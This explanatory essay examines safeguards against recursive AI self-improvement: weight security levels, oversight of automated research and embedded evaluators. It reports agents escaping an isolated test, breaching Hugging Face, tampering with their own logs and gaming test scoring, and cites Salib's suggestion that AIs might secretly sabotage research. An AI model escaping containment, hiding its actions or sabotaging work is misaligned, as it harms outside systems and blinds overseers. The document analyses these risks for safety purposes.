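- **Stunting** gives the AI inferior hardware or data, which also makes it less useful.
- **Tripwires** shut the AI down automatically at signs of danger, but only at the signs that their designers thought of.

Bostrom regards capability control as at best a temporary supplement to motivation selection. Such control can protect people while they work on the AI's aims, but they can't rely on it indefinitely as the AI gets more capable.

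Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that safeguards would fail against an AI far more capable than its keepers. By their reasoning, the keepers can block only the escape routes they think of, and the AI will find others. The argument doesn't depend on listing those routes, since the keepers would block any they could list. Similarly, a chess beginner can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

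Their story of an AI takeover also shows how one safeguard might fail. Conitzer quotes a passage in which the AI's thoughts develop into something like a different language, with different content, so guardrails that look for bad thoughts no longer detect them. He notes that the takeover uses fairly mundane methods, although he suspects that the two chose these mostly to make the story accessible. The argument therefore requires only that the AI find one route its keepers missed, which need not involve new physics.

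Self-improvement makes this worse because the safeguards have to hold again and again. Suppose, for illustration, that every generation has the same chance *q* of getting past them, independently of the others. The probability that they hold for *n* generations is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each generation of a self-improving AI has a 5% chance of breaching its safeguards, the safeguards have about a 60% chance of holding for 10 generations and about a 36% chance of holding for 20. If the self-improvement continues for long enough, a breach becomes almost certain. It will probably happen sooner if later generations are better at finding weaknesses.

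Insufficient safeguards can still be worth having. By the same formula, if better safeguards reduce *q* from 5% to 1%, the chance of a breach within 10 generations drops from about 40% to under 10%. A breach isn't inevitable if the safeguards improve faster than the AI. If *q* starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance of a breach stays below 10% no matter how many generations follow. No one knows whether safeguards could improve that quickly, but the argument from capability doesn't show that they can't.

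### What a more capable AI still needs

Greater intelligence helps only where there are good options to find. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, because the game has so few moves. A chess beginner can't do this, but a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may well lose to a decent club player. Safeguards may similarly reduce an AI's options, even though they can't make people smarter than the AI.

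Physical limits on how fast AI can change the world offer little protection against an escape, because copying model weights to another computer doesn't take decades. These limits do apply elsewhere. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic reasonably argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. So even if AI research speeds up enormously, most people's lives will change at a pace set by slower processes.

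A better reply is that AI depends on hardware. An advanced model needs large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and people own the buildings that house the chips. Conitzer's home-made language model was weak mainly because it lacked computing power. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that wanted better hardware might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a better chance of noticing and limiting it.

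This protection could fail in two ways. The AI might need no new hardware, because better algorithms would let it get more out of the chips it already uses. Or it might copy itself onto other computers. Yampolskiy and Hunt dismiss the idea of pulling the plug because an AI with many copies in the cloud has no single plug to pull. But that argument applies once copies have got out, so it is a reason to keep the weights secure.

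Conitzer mentions that people can use the most advanced models to find and fix security holes. If they do, the relevant gap in ability is between the new model and people helped by the previous one. This gap is much smaller than the one between a superintelligence and people working alone, though it could still be large if a single generation brings a big jump.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that using AI to supervise AI only moves the problem. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it has blind spots. If it is equally capable, someone has to verify the supervisor, and so on without end. But his proof assumes that each supervisor keeps modifying itself, and a company could freeze its supervisor instead. The frozen version would still lack a perfect test, and newer models would eventually surpass it, but people could study it for longer than any model it checks and replace it when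 they choose.

### When people cannot follow the AI's reasoning

So far, the AI has been a more skilful opponent in a contest that people understand. Conitzer suggests that members of his working group disagreed about the conditions for RSI partly because they imagined very different outcomes. The loop might fizzle out, leaving only somewhat better AI. If it does take off, he distinguishes three levels:

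| Outcome | What the AI does | Safeguards that still make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger digital AI | Breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through today's connections | Cybersecurity, including for automated laboratories; monitoring, approval, outside evaluation and shutdown |
| AI that acts in the physical world | Runs factories and robots, builds more of them and perhaps sends out space probes, but reasons in terms people understand | The same, plus physical limits on factories, laboratories, robots and power supplies |
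| AI whose concepts people cannot follow | Changes the world in ways that people see but do not understand | Measures that work without understanding, such as isolation; above all, stopping at an earlier generation |

Conitzer proposes safeguards only for stronger digital AI, where he mentions cybersecurity. The other entries in the last column follow from what each safeguard needs to work.

If the AI acts in the physical world, people can still read a plan for a new factory and refuse it, but they need control over machines as well as computers. Tegmark and Omohundro's locked hardware would help, because they intend it for drones, robots and machines that make DNA as well as for AI chips. A DNA synthesiser that only runs orders that come with a safety proof would protect people even if the AI had escaped from its developer.

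The case in the last row is the hardest for safeguards. Conitzer compares it with asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't give useful advice about the move. Similarly, even an AI that sincerely wanted people's opinions might be unable to explain the choice to them. Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, so people can understand anything given enough time. Conitzer isn't so sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively.

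Human approval would then be little more than a formality. Conitzer doubts that judges often overrule an opaque program that labels a defendant "high-risk", even in bail decisions, which are familiar to them.

Proof checking seems more robust, because a valid proof stays valid even if nobody understands the program. But people have to write the specification in their own concepts, and it can't exclude a harm they can't conceive of. Isolation doesn't require understanding either, as long as nothing gets out, but people may defeat it themselves by building the AI's designs. This reminds Conitzer of the film *Contact*, in which humanity builds a device from alien plans without understanding the science behind it.

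Many people in AI safety hope that AI will do the alignment research when people no longer can. Conitzer supports using AI for some of this research, but he argues that fully automating it is close to a contradiction. Creating the AI that takes over the research would be people's last piece of alignment work, and they would have to get it right without a good grasp of the situations the AI is meant to handle.

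This seems to be the strongest argument that safeguards will be insufficient, because better engineering wouldn't obviously help, but its premise has less evidence than those of the other arguments. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that recursive self-improvement will stop at one level rather than another. If AI becomes unintelligible gradually, people will have time to stop while their safeguards still work. If it happens within a single generation of AI systems, they may get no warning.

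### Would an AI want to improve itself?

The arguments from capability and unintelligibility need the loop to run a long way. One common reason to expect this is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater ability, so a capable AI will try to improve itself whatever it wants. Salib, a law professor, thinks this overlooks a risk to the AI. (He writes of AIs "wanting" and "fearing" things as shorthand for how they would act, without claiming that they have feelings.)

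Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a more capable successor. If the successor has different goals, it will compete with the original for resources, and probably win. Giving the successor a copy of the same goal may not help, because the two are still rivals if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself.

Suppose the original AI and its successor are both trained with the same reward for every paper clip. They may still want different things, because an AI can learn to pursue something that merely went along with reward during its training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the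 same way, the original AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor learned to value casting them. The original could not easily prevent this, because it can't read its own goals from billions of parameters any better than people can.

So the AI faces much the same alignment problem as its human developers. Its behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align its successor. Salib considers all six possible orders. He expects recognition to come first, since most people understand the danger but few can improve AI, and alignment to come last, since nobody has solved it. In that case, an AI at roughly human level would refuse to improve itself until it knew how to do so safely, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

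The limits that Löb's theorem places on proof make it a little more plausible that an AI would object to building its successor, since an AI that demanded proof of its successor's reliability probably wouldn't get it for a long time. But the argument requires an AI that has stable goals, wants to preserve them and can act on that wish. A model without such goals would have no reason to object and could help build its successor.

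The larger problem is that AI can be improved whether or not AIs want it. Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and he regards the use of narrow AI tools to improve AI as a serious danger outside his argument. As of late 2026, AI self-improvement is much closer to this human-driven process. Companies decide to train the next model, supply the chips and assign the research to AI agents. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research because Anthropic gave it the work. The company's motives therefore matter more than the model's, and companies have strong commercial reasons to continue.

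If an AI did object to being replaced, that wouldn't necessarily make people safer. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. He thinks AIs might save people from themselves this way. For the company, however, it would be sabotage by its own research staff and would make the results of safety research unreliable. An AI might instead cooperate, but try to align its successor with its own goals rather than its developers'. In both cases, people would need to monitor the research closely.

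### From insufficient to futile

To conclude that safeguards are futile, and not just insufficient, one must also assume that the loop will reach the extreme case whatever safeguards achieve along the way. None of the arguments above supports that assumption. Security might prevent a thief from starting a second loop. Monitoring might catch a model deceiving its developers while it is still weak enough to shut down, and give them a reason not to build the next one.

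Several of the people who argue for impossibility don't conclude that safeguards are futile. Haider wants to give up on perfect containment so that money and effort can go into monitoring, human oversight and other imperfect measures. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Yampolskiy and Hunt want a pause in AI development but still hold that "safer AI is better than unfettered AI".

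A defender of the futility thesis could reply that companies will ignore the warnings and continue, so safeguards will only delay a bad outcome, or make it worse by encouraging false confidence. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem or from the abilities of a superintelligence.

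## What does security prevent, and could anything else do that work?

Defending the precondition view requires showing that security does something no other safeguard could do, not just that it helps. The argument for this has two parts, one about thieves and the other about a company's own models.

### Keeping the weights in

A thief who has a model's weights escapes the company's monitoring, its approval rules, and any waiting period (a fixed time after training during which a new model may not help improve later ones). The stolen copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but the thief can train them away.

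Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per 750 words or so. At that price, the training budget would pay for more than ten trillion words of output. Current models have different costs, but the gap is so large that running one is probably still far cheaper than making one. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

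Any agreement to slow down also depends on keeping model weights secure. A stolen model normally loses value as its developer builds better ones, but during a pause it remains as good as the best models. Suppose two leading companies pause for six months, and a rival that is a year behind steals one of their models. The rival catches up at once, and if it keeps working, it will be ahead when the pause ends. So a pause makes theft both more tempting and more harmful.

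Securing a model's weights doesn't stop other secrets from leaking. A later RAND report deals with "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Protecting the weights still helps if these insights leak, because a rival has to spend time and money on its own training run.

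### Keeping models in

Oversight covers the places where a company has set it up. Logs record what happens on particular machines, and approval rules apply to particular actions. A model that gets into other systems can act where nobody planned to watch it, and it may also reach the monitoring tools.

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the incident the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their finding that the agents also ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. If a model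 can change its own logs, even an overseer who reads them carefully may be misled.

Security specialists increasingly treat a misaligned model as an insider threat, like an employee who abuses legitimate access. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect defences against AI insiders to overlap substantially with defences against spies. For example, a strict limit on how much data can leave a building helps against both. But some defences against people, such as background checks and the threat of prison, don't carry over to models. The current draft leaves measures designed specifically for misaligned AI to later versions.

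### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual reference for how secure a developer is. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from password guessing to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Not specified |
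| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in the sort of operation they can run over 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim that the system can stop them.

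The number of layers matters because an attacker needs only one route that works. Suppose each of the 38 routes has an independent 2% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all has about a 54% chance of getting in. If every route also has a second, independent barrier that fails 2% of the time, the chance drops to about 1.5%. Real barriers often share weaknesses, so these figures are too optimistic, but they show why RAND asks for more layers rather than one very good one, and why money spent on one route doesn't make up for neglecting another.

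The levels were easier to interpret when attackers' abilities changed slowly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as those behind the breach. An amateur with such a model may be as dangerous as a professional was in 2024. A company could therefore drop to a lower level even if it kept all its defences in place.

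### Where developers stand

Nearly every large developer accepts that weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements shared by 12 companies' policies, but the companies have mostly planned for less than the top security level. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind planned only up to SL4, and Anthropic, the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, wasn't on track to do so in time.

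The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which Anthropic has revised many times, sets security standards for increasingly dangerous models. In May 2025, the company also narrowed one of these, the ASL-3 standard, so that it no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working under a state's influence. These insiders are probably among the people most likely to succeed in stealing a model.

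Outside estimates of AI companies' actual security are similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, puts most developers at SL2 or SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though it says some of Anthropic's measures are closer to SL4. These ratings are informed guesses, because companies keep the details of their security secret, for good reason.

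The same commentary lists several lapses at Anthropic that a company at SL3 should have avoided. In March 2026, a configuration mistake revealed information about its Mythos Preview model, and the company later accidentally published the source code of one of its products. In April, on the day Mythos Preview's limited release began, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's access. The commentary reports no theft of the weights in any of these lapses, but none of them seems to have needed the resources of a state.

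In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. It also considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate the work of top research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but if both dates are right, the hardening could come several months after the automation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that, at the automated-research threshold, the company commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals. That is weaker than a commitment to reach a particular level of security first.

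### What the highest level costs

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. RAND expected that some of the necessary work would take years and probably need help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take massive investment and five years of research and development.

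The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security staff from the AI companies, is trying to make SL5 possible sooner. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

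The six months are realistic only if companies start preparing years earlier. They need special buildings with no outside network connection, and chips that protect the weights even if the rest of the computer is compromised. Chip makers take years to add such features, and current chips don't have all of them. Staff with the greatest access would go through extensive vetting and work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough without the government.

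Some of these measures would slow down research directly. The draft puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the site where the weights are stored. A thief who had defeated every other defence would need about 23 days to copy out two terabytes of weights at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. But the limit also applies to the company's own traffic, and training one model across several sites requires them to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may become infeasible and suggest, speculatively, that staff could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day.

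RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far a company must restrict access to its model weights. Some thought that weights could never be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also disagreed about how much protection security measures provide. One view was that SL3 measures are enough against any attacker, and another was that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

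Anthropic has begun to measure how much extreme security would reduce its productivity. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them. It had also started using some of the controls, though it had given physical security less attention. The roadmap doesn't include the measured effect on productivity.

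A company whose research is speeding up might tolerate even a large slowdown from security. If it now moves twice as fast as before and strict security cuts its speed by a fifth, it would still move 1.6 times as fast as before. But it could fall behind rivals that don't accept the same slowdown.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, as a cheaper first step, requiring roughly SL4 only for internal models that are riskier than the best public one. These include models without safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the company's training systems. The proposal suits RSI well because the models that help build their successors are internal. Automation could also make isolation easier, because a model that only does research for its developer doesn't have to be online, unlike one that serves customers.

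Companies still have weak incentives to pay for all this, since a theft would harm many people besides the company. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. They call for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially, and disclose that several of them work for businesses that would profit from such spending. But the argument about incentives is standard in economics and doesn't depend on who makes it.

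### The breach of Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about the baseline than any rating, because they show what happened when capable models tested a company's defences. The best documented is the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked outside systems to do better on the test.

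METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and Forlini reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

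OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, the security team closed a known gap and rebuilt the affected system. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. |
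| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found that its own agents were behind the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged this publicly. |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first warning, and nine days from the start of the break-in, to work out what its agents were doing. On 17 July it had even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, citing an OpenAI presentation, that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI's agents had used by the time OpenAI asked it to.

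OpenAI has quarantined the main model's weights and delayed training runs. It also now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI reports that the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

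In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, so outsiders may have waited about three months to hear of the earliest cases.

### Two conclusions from the same incidents

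One conclusion is that better security could help a great deal, because OpenAI hadn't used the safeguards it already had. It monitored many of its training runs but not these tests, and it left out protections that it includes in the models it offers customers. OpenAI later found that the usual ChatGPT setup can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

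These are OpenAI's own figures, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so they may be somewhat flattering. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the June alert. But a company can fix the weaknesses OpenAI found without any advance in alignment research. OpenAI's monitors were off, warnings didn't reach the right people, and it wasn't clear who could stop a run.

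The other, less encouraging conclusion is that stronger models might get past much better defences, given how far present ones went to improve a test score. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand, but the agents still got out by using flaws that nobody knew about. They got out again on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system. According to METR and Redwood, the agents already had answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off the answers as legitimate.

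A later incident supports this worry. Cybernews reports that in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, another agent reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In response, OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Cybernews describes only one agent, whereas hundreds took part in July, so the new safeguards may have limited the damage, but a single case is too little evidence to be confident of that.

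The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about how much a company can gain from the obvious safeguards, and the second is about how long that gain will last. Suppose one run in ten goes badly wrong, and better safeguards reduce that to one in a thousand. A company that does a million runs would still have about a thousand failures, and recursive self-improvement would involve an enormous number of runs. Strengthening security is clearly worthwhile at the current baseline, but a hundredfold improvement could still leave too many failures if each is serious enough.

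### Could anything replace security?

Alignment is the most obvious alternative to security. If a model's goals reliably matched its developers' goals, it wouldn't break into other systems, so there would be much less need to contain it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical", but others went along. A company that relies on its models to behave well has to know that they will do so reliably. Until it can establish that, containment limits the harm if they misbehave.

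Even a perfectly aligned model needs protection from theft, because a thief can retrain the copy to serve different aims. Alignment also depends on security during training, since someone who can alter the training data or code can change the goals the model learns. With recursive self-improvement, the altered model may then help train the next one. So alignment could replace part of the security meant to contain the model, but hardly any of the security against theft and tampering.

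Deterrence might also prevent some outside attacks. In Gekker and colleagues' study, experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. A state may leave the model weights alone if it expects serious retaliation. However, deterrence requires detecting the theft and identifying the thief, which takes fairly good security. It is also unlikely to work on a criminal group that expects to stay anonymous, and nobody knows how to threaten a misaligned model credibly.

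Third, weights may stop being worth protecting. RAND points out that once a developer has released a model publicly, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Much the same is true if another company releases an equally capable model. Security at the leading companies then helps only until open models catch up.

That time may still be worth a lot. If open models are six months behind, and the leading company is improving at twice the old rate, the gap amounts to a year of progress at the old rate. Defenders could use those months to fix weaknesses before everyone has access to a model as capable as the leading company's. But if open models stay close behind, keeping the weights secret can't prevent a second, unsupervised loop for long, so the outward case becomes much weaker. The inward case remains, because a company still has to stop its own agents from attacking its systems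 and other people's, whatever models are available for download.

Security isn't strictly necessary for a good outcome. Things could go well without it if nobody tried to steal the weights, or if a thief did nothing terrible with them. But a developer can't reliably control how its most capable model is used, or how fast others build on it, unless it can keep that model secure. How much security this takes depends on who wants the model. If RSI makes it so valuable that stealing it becomes a top priority for the most capable states, the relevant standard is SL5, which the task force hopes to make available in 2028 or 2029. By Anthropic's estimate, AI could automate the research one or two years before that.

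## Can people oversee research done mostly by machines?

Security can keep an AI model inside a company's systems, but the model may still do bad work there. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can spoil a dataset, misreport an experiment or pass a fault on to the next model. Oversight is meant to catch such problems. It requires people to see what the AI did, understand it, judge whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, act in time.

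Each step depends on the ones before it. Let *s* be the chance that people see a problem, *u* the chance that they understand what they have seen, *j* the chance that they then judge it correctly, and *a* the chance that they act in time. The chance that they correct the problem is

*s* × *u* × *j* × *a*

If *u* is 30% and the other three are 90%, people correct about 22% of problems. Perfect logging would raise *s* to 100% but the total only to 24%, while doubling *u* to 60% would raise the total to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can spend heavily on monitoring and still have poor oversight.

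### Where automation strains each step

It gets harder to see what the machines are doing because the work grows faster than the number of people who could check it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main research platform. Software developers elsewhere have a milder version of the problem. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews) had reached 2.09 times the baseline. If a team still spends the same hours on review, a request that used to get 20 minutes now gets less than 10.

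People outside the company see much less. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A regulator who starts paying attention at release would miss that period, when the model may already be helping to build the next one.

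A programmer who writes code knows what it is for, but someone reviewing code written by Claude has to work that out. Pu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, reviewers of a self-improving system should be able to identify what changed and why the system accepted the change. One way to find out is to read the AI's reasoning, and Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, tells Cybernews that inspecting agents' reasoning and behaviour is crucial. But OpenAI has said that reading a model's reasoning has become less reliable.

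Reviewers who are short of time tend to judge by scores, which can mislead them. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while the correctness of its work, measured independently, falls. If the system is also allowed to revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the criteria changed. Reviewers therefore need a standard the system can't alter. In much research, the only such standard is the opinion of an experienced researcher, who has limited time.

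For the last step, Cao suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and to recognise how serious it could be. This is useful because the two can be weeks apart. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs but failed to understand and judge them, and the company took about eight more weeks to work out what its agents were doing.

A delay in noticing a fault does more harm when a system improves itself, because later versions inherit the fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a self-improving system picked up an insecure coding practice from a contaminated test. Its successors inherited the practice and kept writing insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean test. People can return to a version from before the fault, but they lose all the good work done since. The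 longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more reluctant a company will be to go back.

### How many reviewers would 30,000 agents need?

A rough calculation shows how large the reading problem is. The 30,000 agents are Anthropic's figure, and the other assumptions are invented. Each agent makes 10 decisions a day that are worth checking, and a person needs 2 minutes to check one:

30,000 × 10 × 2 minutes = 600,000 minutes = 10,000 hours

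At eight hours a day, that is 1,250 full-time reviewers. Agents also work at weekends, so a company whose reviewers work five days a week would need 1,750. If each decision takes 10 minutes to check, all of these numbers are five times as large.

A rich company could pay 1,250 people. It would have more trouble finding that many who can judge AI research, and it would need more of them whenever it added agents. The obvious alternative is to check a random sample:

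| Share of decisions checked | Full-time reviewers | Chance that a single bad decision goes unread | Chance that 100 bad decisions all go unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 99% | 37% |
| 5% | 62.5 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 125 | 90% | Under 0.01% |
| 100% | 1,250 | 0% | 0% |

Random checks are good at finding repeated mistakes. If agents make the same mistake 100 times a day, even a 5% sample will almost certainly include it. But a small sample is very likely to miss a single bad decision, such as one harmful change to the data that will train the next model. The table also overstates the chance of catching a bad decision, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every one they read. If they recognise only half, a single bad decision has a 99.5% chance of getting through when reviewers check 1% of the work.

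Reviewers do much better if they can concentrate on the decisions that matter. Suppose one decision in a thousand is important. That makes 300 a day, and a company would need only 19 reviewers to spend half an hour on each. But it would be difficult to identify the right 300.

### Human approval and rubber stamps

Companies can identify some important decisions by type, without predicting their consequences. The National Law Review suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Changes to auditing and rollback procedures should require the same approval, since they affect the oversight of everything that follows.

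Such a list will miss important decisions that look routine. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the damage came from an instruction the system added while trying to do better on a test. An approval rule would catch this only if it covered every lasting change to an agent's instructions, and the number of approvals would then rise again.

Cao warns that engineers may become "rubber stamps" because they can't check the agents' work in time. Approval can become a formality even when there is enough time. An approver who sees 300 proposals a month, one of them bad, would be right 299 times out of 300 if she approved them all. Each refusal immediately delays the research and annoys her colleagues, while the harm from a wrong approval may appear several generations later, when nobody remembers who signed it.

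The National Law Review proposes making one senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system. That person would have the authority to pause the system, enough understanding to know when to pause it, and written procedures for monitoring it and referring problems to people. The proposal is modeled on financial regulation, where firms must name the people who supervise their automated trading systems and can't avoid liability by blaming the software.

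The threat of liability would give the approver a good reason to refuse, which she otherwise lacks. It would do less to help her understand what she is approving. A supervisor at a trading firm can normally ask the programmers how an algorithm works, but the head of a largely automated laboratory may have no colleague who knows, and liability doesn't change that. She might sensibly refuse anything she can't follow. That would make approval meaningful but slow, and a company in a hurry might replace her with someone less strict.

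A company can at least test whether its approvers are paying attention. Airports insert fake images of weapons among the X-ray pictures of luggage and count how many the staff miss. An AI company could mix proposals with known faults into the queue. If approvers accept most of them, the approval step does little to stop faulty proposals. The method covers only faults that people can think of, but it lets the company estimate *j* from data instead of guessing.

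### Outsiders inside the company

Approvers also work for a company that wants its next model, so an independent check on them is desirable. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 for every leading AI company. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process as well as the finished model. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. By November, Amodei wanted legislation to include them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

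Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see much of this material and publish their conclusions.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what was removed.

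Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR has.

METR's earlier work suggests that outside reviewers can spot important gaps in a company's reasoning well before they measure how much AI is speeding up its research. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly this happening at Anthropic.

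That review also shows a problem of timing, because the public didn't see its criticism until about three months after the February report it concerned. Embedded evaluators should be quicker, because they don't have to wait for the company to write a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to employees.

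Six people are very few for this work. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. With 30,000 agents, there would be 5,000 for each evaluator, though this ratio somewhat overstates the problem because an evaluator's main task is to check the company's oversight, not repeat it. For example, six people could examine how often approvers refuse a proposal, or follow 20 alerts from start to finish.

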